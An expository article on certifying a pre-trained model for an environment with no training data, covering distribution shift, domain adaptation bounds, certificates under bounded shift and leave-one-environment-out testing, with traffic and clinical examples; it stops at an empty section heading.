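# Certifying a pre-trained model for an operating environment it has no data from

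## What has to be decided, and what the certifier may know

Certifying a pre-trained model for a new operating environment means deciding whether people may use it in a setting that supplied none of its training data. A hospital faces this decision when it adopts a risk calculator that another hospital developed, as does a road agency when the only detailed traffic recordings come from another state. Collecting new data and retraining would avoid the question, but that takes time and money, and for a rare disease there may never be enough cases. The certifier, meaning whoever is accountable for the decision, must then judge from weaker evidence.

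### A Californian model on a Tennessee road

Road agencies want to know how densely vehicles fill each stretch of a freeway and how fast they move, but detectors cover only scattered points. Traffic state estimation fills in the values between those points. A data-driven model does this using a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs come close to recorded correct answers, called labels. Here, each label is the true density of vehicles at one place and time. A model is pre-trained if its training is finished before the current user receives it.

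Mupupuni, Guntu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Science based AI model certification for new operational environments* that the readily available traffic data come mainly from California and may not represent traffic in a state such as Tennessee. The Californian recordings, from the federal Next Generation Simulation programme, are short and old. According to Federal Highway Administration fact sheets, the *US Highway 101 Dataset* holds 45 minutes of traffic recorded in Los Angeles on June 15, 2005, and the *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* covers about 500 metres of road in Emeryville, recorded on April 13 of that year.

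Interstate 24 near Nashville is a different sort of road, carrying about 150,000 vehicles a day on four to five lanes in each direction, with heavy trucks making up 10 to 15% of traffic, according to *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their team installed 276 cameras over 4.2 miles of it, so Tennessee now has better data for that stretch than California ever had. No other American freeway had a comparable multi-mile record when the paper was written. The question of how to certify a model without local data remains open for the rest of Tennessee.

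California is the source environment, where the training data came from, and Tennessee is the target environment, where the agency wants to use the model. Mupupuni and colleagues used the two states only as motivation and ran their experiment on simulated traffic.

### What a certificate contains

Developers usually judge a model by its test error, which measures how often or how far it goes wrong on labelled cases held back from training. Certification requires more, and is harder for learned models. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that aviation software is normally certified by tracing each requirement to specific lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on numbers fitted during training. They compare a radar, where engineers can model every step from known physics, with a camera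 connected to a neural network, where they can only test the system on many cases and analyse the results statistically. Those statistics are valid only if the model stays fixed after testing.

The result of such an exercise, if it succeeds, is a certificate:

*Error in environment E is at most e, with confidence 1 − d, given assumptions A.*

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states its certificate in almost this form and shows how to obtain one. The certifier draws *n* labelled cases at random from E, counts the errors, and then finds the largest true error rate at which so few errors would occur with probability *d*. If that rate is no greater than *e*, the certificate holds. Suppose 29 cases produce no errors. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would produce this result with probability 0.9 to the power 29, or about 0.047, so the certifier can state an error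 of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The confidence applies to the procedure, meaning that a certifier who repeated it with fresh samples would issue a false bound no more than one time in twenty.

A test score from California usually comes without a confidence level, which is easy to add. But it cannot certify a model for Tennessee because it was measured in the wrong environment E, and more Californian cases do not fix that. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, acknowledges this problem. The classifiers made errors on about 2% of the test images they accepted, well inside the certified limit of 5%. However, the guarantee covers only clean images from the same source as the data behind the certificate, and the experiments could not verify that even the official test images met that condition. An audit catalogue for machine learning, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021),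 separately requires a representative test set and a field test under realistic conditions with entirely new data.

The effect of the wrong E varies a good deal. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, reports a traffic-safety model with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 in the cities it was trained on and 0.83 in a city left out of training. Medicine has worse cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. The c-statistic is the probability that a model ranks a patient who goes on to have the disease above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Some of the fall may be overfitting, since the first figure comes from the developers' own patients. About a third of it came from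 the new patients being more alike and so harder to rank.

The hip-fracture example is more worrying because the test looked respectable. A model that read X-rays scored 0.78 on images set aside at random. The score dropped to 0.52 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were similar in age, sex and other such respects, and whose images were taken on the same kind of scanner and ordered with the same priority. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from patient characteristics and hospital routine. Although the images came from several sites, a random split of the pooled images could not have revealed this, because both parts contained the same regularities.

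A certifier can sometimes extend a source certificate to the target by accepting a weaker bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives such a bound for a tool that flags machine-written text. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the reference population is at most α, and the total variation distance between the reference and new populations is δ. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Then the false-alarm rate in the new population, averaged over the data used to set up the tool, is at most α + δ. For example, a 5% bound and a distance of 0.03 give a new bound of 8%. But somebody has to justify the 0.03, and a small sample from the new population cannot do so if nothing limits what its documents may look like, so the difficulty moves from *e* into A.

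### Three ways for environments to differ

The assumptions in A are mostly about what changes between source and target. Here x is an input and y is its label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes three cases.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, in which the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

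In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. Disease diagnosis is the standard example. Influenza causes the same symptoms in January as in July but is more common in January, so a cough is stronger evidence of influenza then. A certifier who knows the new frequencies can correct for this.

Conditional shift is a change in P(y | x) that new frequencies alone don't explain. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system trained in one region will give the wrong word in another, and the error can't be detected by examining the drink.

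The kind of shift between two roads depends on the model's inputs as much as on the roads. Many roadside detectors report occupancy, the share of the time that a vehicle is over the sensor. A truck stays over the sensor longer than a car does, so the same occupancy means fewer vehicles per kilometre on a road full of trucks. For a model whose only input is occupancy, moving from a Californian commuter road to a Tennessee freight corridor is therefore a conditional shift. If vehicle length is also an input, the same move may be only a covariate shift.

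The certifier needs to know which kind of shift it faces because the remedies differ greatly in what they require. Priye and colleagues tested a system that directs users' requests to the right service and declines when unsure, with a target of 90% correct among the requests it accepts. When requests that fitted no service rose to 30% of the total, a form of label shift, accuracy on accepted requests fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the exact new frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting by inputs could not correct a conditional shift that left the inputs unchanged. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored accuracy under a mild shift by roughly halving the share of requests the system accepted. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated system declined every request.

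*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) builds the same asymmetry into a formal deployment certificate. One of the certificate's error terms measures conditional shift, and estimating it requires labels from the target.

### Five levels of knowledge about the target

The certifier's options depend on what information is available about the target environment. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether test data from the new environment are absent, unlabelled or labelled. Certifiers need slightly finer categories, because they may have a good description of the environment even without test data, and a handful of labelled cases provides much less evidence than years of service.

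In the least informed case, the certifier knows only general laws, such as that vehicles do not vanish between two junctions. The certifier can still simulate traffic, run the model on it and compute the physics residual, which is the amount by which the predictions violate a known governing equation. A large residual counts against the model, but a small one is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because predicting empty roads everywhere also satisfies the conservation equation.

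A written description adds details such as the number of lanes, the share of trucks, the gradients and the weather. Gariel and colleagues ask applicants to list every external condition the system may meet and the proportions in which to expect them. The certifier can compare this list with the conditions in the training data and begin to define an operating envelope, the set of environments for which the model is fit. The certifier may also find reason in a description to suspect conditional shift, as with the trucks, but cannot measure the shift from the description alone.

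The agency may have unlabelled inputs from the target, such as detector readings from a Tennessee road where it doesn't know the true densities. It can compare these readings directly with the Californian ones. It can also make a label-free accuracy estimate, which is an estimate of accuracy in the target made from its inputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that do this. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a stricter procedure, which takes labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs and either rejects or returns a classifier. If it returns one, the classifier's error in the target is at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. The procedure must also accept, with the same probability, when the two sets of inputs follow the same distribution, so it cannot always reject. In its basic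 form, the guarantee assumes that one rule labels both environments correctly, which excludes conditional shift. The procedure also trains its own classifier, whereas a certifier usually has to judge an existing one.

The largest single step on the scale comes when the certifier has a few labelled cases from the target and can count errors there. If those cases are a random sample of the intended use, the calculation with 29 cases applies directly, and A no longer has to include any claim about how Tennessee resembles California.

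A record of operation is the richest evidence because it can reveal rare failures and gradual change. Van Calster and colleagues describe the performance of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted 5.6% mortality, and the observed rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6%, while the observed rate had fallen to 2.8%. The model's ability to rank patients had barely changed, so a certifier who monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which concerns updates to models already in service, concludes that under drift there is no fixed quantity to certify. A certificate based on a record therefore has to specify whether it covers the average over the whole record or only a recent window.

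### Data for adapting and data for accepting

Mupupuni and colleagues want to judge pre-trained models with "minimal or no additional data". Phrases like this can refer either to how much target data it takes to make a model good in the target environment or to how much it takes to find out whether the model is already good there. People often answer the first question when asked the second.

Adapting a model requires enough data to determine every parameter that changes, whereas accepting it requires showing that its error rate is below a limit. Yu and colleagues note in their survey that even where data are too scarce to improve a model, it may still be possible to decide whether and where to use it. Theorists study a related difference in data requirements under the name PAC verification. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes a setting in which a weak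 verifier works with a powerful but untrusted helper, aiming to use fewer labelled cases than learning alone would take.

The number of labelled cases needed to accept a model rises sharply as its true error approaches the permitted limit, and can exceed what anyone has. In one example from Priye and colleagues, the limit is 10% error, the confidence is 95% and the model's true error is 5%. The certifier then needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of being able to grant the certificate. If the certificate has to hold separately for each of fifty groups, the certifier needs 450 cases per group. If the true error is 9%, still within the limit, that rises to 13,407 per group.

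The two uses also compete for the same cases. If the agency refits its model on 200 labelled observations from Tennessee and then scores it on those 200, the score will overstate how well the model performs there. Gariel and colleagues require certification data to be kept separate from development data, and even collected on separate flights. An adapted model is also a new model, so any certificate the old one had does not cover it.

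### The possible verdicts

A certifier can let the agency use the model as it is, allow it within limits, require adaptation first, or reject it. Mupupuni and colleagues have three categories (reuse, refine and discard), which leave out use within limits, though that is often the most sensible option. For example, the certifier could allow the model only on roads with few trucks, or require that uncertain cases go to a person.

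The natural verdict is to adapt the model first when the certifier knows what has changed. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a clinical study in which the model had already performed adequately in the new setting. The researchers still updated it before using it, because they knew that two of its predictors had changed over time and that their patients would include outpatients, while the original model was developed on inpatients only.

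A certifier can reject a model because the evidence shows that its error is too high, or only because the evidence doesn't establish that the error is low enough. In the example above, with 179 cases, an acceptable model is still rejected one time in five. More labelled cases could reverse a rejection of the second kind, so the certifier should record which kind it was.

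## When transfer can be expected to work

A certificate for a new environment is only as reliable as its assumptions A, and without labels from the target, it depends on them almost entirely. Learning theorists have studied which assumptions are strong enough for about twenty years, under the name domain adaptation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the field's best-known result, a bound on target error.

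### A bound with one unmeasurable term

The bound concerns classifiers that choose between two answers. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, such as all the straight lines that might separate two groups of points. For any classifier h in H,

*target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.*

An ordinary test in the source environment measures the source error. The divergence d measures how much the input distributions of the two environments differ in ways that matter to classifiers in H. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Unlabelled inputs from both environments are enough to estimate it. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

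The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h\*. If h is wrong about a target input, either h\* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½d. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h\*.

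One part of λ is an error rate in the target, which the certifier cannot measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable" and notes that calculating a value for it usually requires some labelled target data. Without labels, the certifier has to argue that λ is small. For a model that uses detector occupancy to decide whether a road is congested, the certifier would have to argue that one cut-off could work for both a Californian commuter road and a Tennessee freight corridor, which is doubtful given how trucks affect occupancy.

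Enlarging H does not solve the problem because, although it can only lower λ, it also raises d. A richer set of classifiers contains more pairs that might disagree at different rates in the two environments. The bound must also include an allowance for error in estimating d from samples, which grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10, far below that of a typical neural network, and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 57 percentage points. With a million inputs from each, it is still about 7. The bound is useful for seeing what transfer depends on, but it is rarely tight enough to certify a model.

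### Why covariate shift is too weak

The bound shows that a small divergence (small d) and a good joint classifier (small λ) are together sufficient for transfer to work. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions does not guarantee successful transfer. For any algorithm, and any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, there is a task that has covariate shift and satisfies that one condition, but on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

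Transfer can fail even when covariate shift holds and the divergence is small. Suppose points are closely spaced along a line, with source inputs only on the odd-numbered points and target inputs only on the even-numbered ones. Any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each, so d is close to zero for classifiers that cut the line at a threshold. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both environments and so no input's label can differ between them. If every odd point has the label 0, the even points could still all be 0 or all be 1. The algorithm receives identical data in both cases, and the target error rates of whatever classifier it returns add up to 100% across the two, so at least one must be 50% or more.

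Answers in nature don't alternate like this, but using that fact to rule out the construction means assuming that nearby inputs have similar answers, which covariate shift doesn't include. Requiring every target input to be possible in the source doesn't rule it out either, because the construction still works if the missing points have a tiny probability there. Ben-David and colleagues add that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so an assumption about identical inputs is of little use for certifying a model that works on photographs.

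The usual remedy for covariate shift is reweighting, which gives labelled source cases more weight when similar inputs are common in the target. The same paper describes a pair of tasks in which reweighting corrects the model in the first and makes it fail in the second. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The available classifiers output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best one for the source has its threshold at 0.7 and is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, a source error of 10%. All the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.

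If the target labels there are 1, as in the source, the source-trained classifier is always wrong. Reweighting gives more weight to the source cases above 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1 and removes the error. But if the target labels there are 0, the source-trained classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. Both tasks have the same labelled source cases and the same unlabelled target inputs.

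The certifier can't use covariate shift to decide when to reweight, even though the task that reweighting ruins violates it. The odd and even points can be placed between 0.9 and 1, so that source inputs there fall on odd points with label 1 and target inputs fall on even points, labeled 1 in one version of the task and 0 in the other. Both versions satisfy covariate shift and have a good joint classifier, and the paper uses them to prove that these two assumptions together are also insufficient. The bound does indicate the problem here, because half the divergence is about 0.9, and adding the source error and λ brings the bound above 100% in both tasks.

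### How the need for data grows

These theorems allow unlimited data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, asked how much data an algorithm would need under covariate shift when nearly everything else is favourable. In one version of their theorem, every target input has the same answer, so the right classifier is either "always 0" or "always 1". A single labelled target case would settle which. Every possible target input also occurs in the source, at least half as often as in the target. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ from labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs unless the two samples together number at least

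*√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N),*

where N is the number of possible inputs. Take inputs made of 40 yes-or-no entries, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and set both ε and δ to 5%. The samples must then total about 940,000. With 100 entries, the figure is about a million billion.

A square root appears because the algorithm learns about target answers only when a target input matches a labelled source input, and matches are rare until the samples reach roughly that size. For a certifier, the comparison with the single labelled case matters more than the exact formula.

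Stronger assumptions give more hopeful results. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, show that any class of classifiers learnable in a fixed environment stays learnable under covariate shift, with only a polynomial increase in training cases, if the two distributions meet certain conditions. Much also depends on prior knowledge. According to lecture slides by Ben-David (2012), *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, labelled source data are enough when a small class is known to contain a perfect classifier for the source, provided the source covers the target's inputs. The lower bound above applies when the class is known only to contain a perfect classifier for the target.

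Data from many source environments don't remove the need for assumptions either. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider diagnostic tools that well-funded hospitals develop and rural clinics would like to use. If the hospitals all serve identical populations and the rural population is very different, data from more hospitals provide no information about it. The paper therefore aims for a relative guarantee. In any target environment, the learned model must do almost as well as the classifier that does worst there, among those that do well in every source environment. This guarantee is valuable if the hospitals are varied enough that all of those classifiers also do well in the rural clinic. Otherwise, it permits a large error.

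Dwork and colleagues also find that a labelled sample from the target does not reduce the worst-case need for source data until the sample is about large enough to learn from on its own. This result is about learning a model, so it doesn't affect the 29-case test for accepting one.

### Judging a finished model is no easier

Finding a finished model's error rate in the target requires, in general, as much information as finding how answers relate to inputs there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a certifier knows everything about the source, including its labels, and knows the distribution of target inputs. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible relation between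 input and answer in the target.

In an invented example, 10% of patients at the source hospital have an infection. Of those, 80% cough, as do 20% of the other patients. A crude model diagnoses the infection in everyone who coughs and is wrong for 20% of patients there. The only thing the certifier knows about the target hospital is that half its patients cough, compared with 26% at the source.

An epidemic may have raised the infection rate to 50%. This is label shift, and the model's error stays at 20%. Alternatively, local doctors may refer people because they cough, in which case 31% of coughing patients have the infection, as at the source. This is covariate shift, and the error rises to 36%. Or wildfire smoke may be making uninfected people cough while the infection rate stays at 10%. In that case the relation between coughing and infection has changed, and the error is 44%. All three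 explanations fit the certifier's evidence.

So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues say their own estimator has this limit too.

Even a certifier who somehow knew that covariate shift held could be left with a wide range of possible target errors. Suppose a model is perfect on source inputs spread evenly over 0 to 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly over 0.5 to 1.5. Half of the target inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, where the model is right on the source inputs and covariate shift keeps the answers the same. The other half lie between 1 and 1.5, where there are no source inputs and the model could be right about all, some or none of the cases. Any target error from 0 to 50% therefore fits the evidence, however many more source cases the certifier collects.

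The certifier could lower the error bound by collecting labels for inputs between 1 and 1.5. If the model were right on all 29 randomly chosen labelled cases from that range, its error there would be at most 10% with 95% confidence. Half the target inputs fall in that range, so the bound for the whole target would fall from 50% to 5%.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures such ignorance by computing how uncertain the target labels remain given all the source and target data. It proves that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on the error of any learning method. The calculation needs prior probabilities for the possible true rules, and in a case like this one, someone would have to supply them for the inputs above 1.

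### Overlap with a stable relation

Covariate shift becomes a useful assumption once the source covers the target's inputs well. Ben-David bounds the target error using C, the smallest ratio of any input's frequency in the source to its frequency in the target. If the correct answers are the same in both environments, the target error is at most the source error divided by C, because the inputs the model gets wrong can be at most 1/C times as common in the target as in the source. For example, if the source error is 2% and no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, the target error is at most 4%.

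The rule gives a weak bound for models with an appreciable source error. At 10% error, a single input that is ten times as common in the target as in the source raises the bound to 100%. In the example with inputs up to 1.5, C is zero and the rule gives no bound. The certifier could still let the model handle inputs below 1 and send the rest to a person, which keeps the model within the region of overlap.

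Unlabelled target inputs can show that overlap fails if some of them are in regions where the source has no cases, but confirming overlap is harder. According to Ben-David, learning the density ratio between source and target at every point may take unrealistically large target samples, so in practice a certifier has to compare broader groups of inputs and assume that the model's errors are not concentrated in a small part of a group.

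If we assume smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs usually have the same label, we can infer labels for inputs that fall between source cases. The simplest method of this kind gives each target input the label of the nearest source case. The slides state a guarantee for this method when few inputs lie close to a boundary between labels. The guarantee is valid, but part of the error it allows shrinks very slowly with more data. With ten input variables, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many labelled source cases.

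Unlabelled inputs, however many there are, provide no evidence about whether the relation between inputs and answers is stable. Labelled cases do, and a few can be enough to refute stability if they match source cases in every recorded respect but repeatedly have different answers. The best support for assuming stability is a reason to think that the inputs include everything that affects the answer. Ben-David considers the assumption reasonable for tagging parts of speech, where the surrounding words largely determine the tag. It isn't reasonable when the inputs include occupancy but not vehicle length, which also affects the answer.

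### Pure label shift

If only the frequencies of the answers change, the certifier can work out the new frequencies from unlabelled inputs. In the hospital example, 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others cough, so if half of all patients cough, the infection rate must be 50%. The certifier can then reweight the source results by answer to calculate the model's error in the new environment. The method fails if the inputs look the same whatever the answer is, since every set of frequencies would then fit.

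Unlabeled data can show that this assumption is false. Under pure label shift, the share of patients who cough must lie between 20% and 80%, so a hospital where 90% cough violates the assumption. Data on more symptoms allow more such tests, because a single infection rate has to account for all of them. Passing these tests is weaker evidence, because the referral and wildfire explanations both fitted the same figure of 50%. An independent source for the frequencies, such as a disease registry, helps much more. If the registry reports an infection rate of 12% where the inputs imply 50%, something other than the frequency of infection has changed.

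The assumption also fails when the operating environment includes a class that is missing from the source data. If the source data covers only two diseases, reweighting it can't produce cases of a third.

### A shared mechanism

The right explanation in the hospital example depends on what caused the extra coughing. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, built a theory of transfer on this kind of question. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that the literature on generalising from studies consists mostly of "threats", or accounts of what might go wrong. They want "licensing assumptions", conditions under which a result may be carried over, and they suspect that researchers avoid stating these because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. That is a reason to write A on the certificate, where other people can criticise it.

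Suppose a treatment was tested in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and somebody wants to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the New York effect is the average of the Los Angeles age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages. Say the treatment helps 10 in every 100 younger people and 30 in every 100 older people, and that 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger but only 40% in New York. The treatment then helps 16 in 100 people in Los Angeles and 22 in 100 in New York.

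Now suppose the researchers have no record of age, only a score for language proficiency, which varies with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. The scores differ between the cities. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to reweight the result. The recorded data can't distinguish these possibilities, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

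A selection diagram records the assumptions. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A variable without a marker is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. In the hospital example, the marker would point to infection if the difference were due to an epidemic, and to coughing if it were due to wildfire smoke. Algebraic rules applied to the diagram determine whether the effect in the new population can be calculated from the trial and observations there, and which formula to use. For the average effect of a treatment, if the rules can't produce a formula, none exists under those assumptions. If every variable had a marker, nothing learned from the trial could be transferred.

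The theory concerns the effects of treatments, so a certifier cannot apply it directly to a model's test score. As in the theory, though, the certifier has to say which mechanisms might differ and defend each claim that one doesn't. On a freeway, conservation of vehicles holds in every state, but the speed drivers choose at a given density depends on habit, road design and traffic mix, so it would get a marker as a mechanism that might differ. A shared law supports only the part of a prediction that it determines.

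Experiments in many settings support physical laws, which is the best evidence a certifier will get for any shared mechanism. Causal diagrams can be partly tested. They often imply that two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed, and data that contradict this refute the diagram. But it may be impossible to test a claim about an unmeasured variable, such as age in the second version of the trial, against the data. Support for that claim has to come from knowledge of the two cities.

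### A shift of bounded size

A certifier may be willing to say that the shift will be small, but not what kind of shift it will be. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns a limit on the shift's size into a certificate. It measures size by the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of inputs and answers in the source and target. If p and q are the probabilities of each possible case in the source and target, the distance is the square root of half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all cases. It is 0 if the environments are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

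For a classifier with source error ε and a target no further than ρ from the source,

*target error ≤ ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),*

so long as ρ² is at most 1 − √ε. The formula needs nothing about the model except its source error, so it works for a neural network of any size. Earlier certificates of this type required the model to be smooth in a way that is hard to verify for large networks. A version for finite samples adds allowances for estimating ε.

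For a source error of 2%, the formula gives the values below. For comparison, the middle column shows an equally large rise in the frequency of a disease that 10% of the source patients have.

| Hellinger distance | Disease frequency rises from 10% to | Certified target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 57.9% |

The certificate covers every kind of shift of the given size, so its limit can be higher than necessary for a particular kind. If the disease rate rose from 10% to 20% and nothing else changed, the error could not exceed 4%, even if all of the model's mistakes were on sick patients, but the certificate allows 7.8%. When Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in label frequencies for two datasets, the errors always stayed within the certified limits and were usually well below them.

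Under the worst kind of shift, the error reaches the limit that the formula gives. In another of their experiments, a classifier sorted handwritten digits into low and high. In the training images, low digits were green and high digits were red, and the classifier learned the colours. They then mixed in images with the colours swapped. If one image in ten is swapped and the classifier gets all of those wrong, its error is 10%. The distance is about 0.23, and for a perfect source score the formula also gives 10%. Tightening the formula would therefore require further assumptions about the shift.

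The certifier still needs a value for ρ, which Weber and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Under pure label shift, the answer frequencies determine the distance, so a registry could supply it. Under covariate shift, the distance depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data could in principle provide an estimate, but the paper describes doing this for realistic data as largely an open problem. Under a general shift, the distance depends on target labels the certifier doesn't have, which is also the problem with λ in the Ben-David bound.

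In practice, the value of ρ can depend on who chooses it. A developer who wants approval has a reason to pick a small one. A regulator could set the same value for a whole class of uses, but the actual distance between two environments, such as California and Tennessee, could still exceed it. A certifier could also measure the distances between environments that already have labels and assume that the new one is no further away. That is a reasonable guess if the known environments are varied, but it may be wrong.

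It is probably better to start with the error the agency can tolerate and calculate the largest distance the formula permits. If the model's source error is 2% and the agency can tolerate 10%, that distance is about 0.127, as large as a rise in disease frequency from 10% to 23%. People who know the target can then debate whether the change is likely to be larger than that, which is easier than estimating the distance outright. Unlabelled inputs provide one firm check. The distance between the two sets of inputs cannot exceed the distance between the full environments, so a reliable estimate above 0.127 from the inputs alone would show that the environments are too far apart for the formula to guarantee 10%. An estimate below 0.127 would leave open whether the answers had changed too.

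## Testing on environments left out of training, and telling sound transfer from luck

Each certificate in the previous section depended on an assumption that the certifier could defend but not fully test without labels from the target. Labelled data from several other environments allow a more direct approach. The certifier keeps one whole environment out of training and scores the model on it as a stand-in for the target. The score reflects every kind of shift between the training environments and the held-out one, including conditional shift.

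### Counting environments instead of cases

A single score of this kind is weak evidence, because some environments are much easier than others. PACS, a standard test collection, shows the same kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports results for an ordinary classifier trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, for each style in turn. The classifier was right on 97.8% of photographs, 88.1% of paintings, 79.1% of sketches and 77.9% of cartoons. A certifier would have expected an error of about 2% in a new style after holding out only the photographs, but about 22% after holding out only the cartoons.

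Scoring more photographs would have made the 2% more precise but no closer to the error on cartoons. Cases from one environment share its peculiarities, which on a road include the detectors, the drivers' habits and the mix of vehicles. A year of readings from one freeway may contain millions of cases, but they count as only one sample when the claim is about new freeways.

Suppose the certifier decides beforehand what counts as failure in an environment, such as an error above 10%. Let p be the share of environments in which the model would fail. If the certifier picks k environments at random, the model passes in all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. This is the same calculation as for the 29 labelled cases, but with environments instead of cases. For ten environments, the probability is 5% when p is about 26%, so after ten passes out of ten the certifier can say with 95% confidence only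 that the model fails in at most about 26% of environments. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 passes without a failure.

| Environments tested | Upper bound on p if all pass | Upper bound on p if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

These figures hold only if each pass is certain, so the certifier also needs enough labelled cases within each environment to tell a pass from a failure. The bound is on how common failure is, so the agency can't use it to determine whether its own road is one where the model fails.

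The calculation assumes that the tested environments are a random sample from a population that includes the target. Results from ten Californian freeways support a claim about Californian freeways. Extending that claim to Tennessee means treating the two states' roads as one population, and the trucks are a reason not to. In practice, the sample is usually whatever someone happened to measure. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a stream gauge, and that the amount of public river data from a country rises strongly with its gross domestic product, so a flood model that does well at thousands of gauges has succeeded mainly in places that could afford them.

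Few certifiers will find 59 comparable environments. With only four or five, counting successes establishes little, so the argument for transfer must rest partly on knowing why the model succeeded where it did.

### Running the test

The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) calls the usual procedure leave-one-domain-out, where a domain is an environment. For certification, it could run as follows.

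1. Write down what counts as one environment and what counts as failure there.
2. Set aside all the data from one environment, including its unlabelled inputs.
3. Train on the rest, and use only the rest to choose the model's inputs and settings and to decide when training should stop.
4. Score the model once on the environment set aside.
5. Start again from an untrained model with the next environment set aside, until each has had its turn.
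6. Report the score in every environment, because a good average can hide a failure.

Ten rounds produce ten different models, none of which is the one the agency wants to use, so the results are evidence about the training recipe. They apply to a finished model only if the recipe reliably produces models that behave alike, and the experiments on random seeds below show that it often doesn't. The ten training sets also overlap heavily, so the ten results are not fully independent and the 26% is approximate.

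A certifier who cannot retrain a finished model needs to test it in environments that its developer never used. These tests evaluate the model being certified, but they rely on the developer's account of what went into training.

### How the test goes wrong

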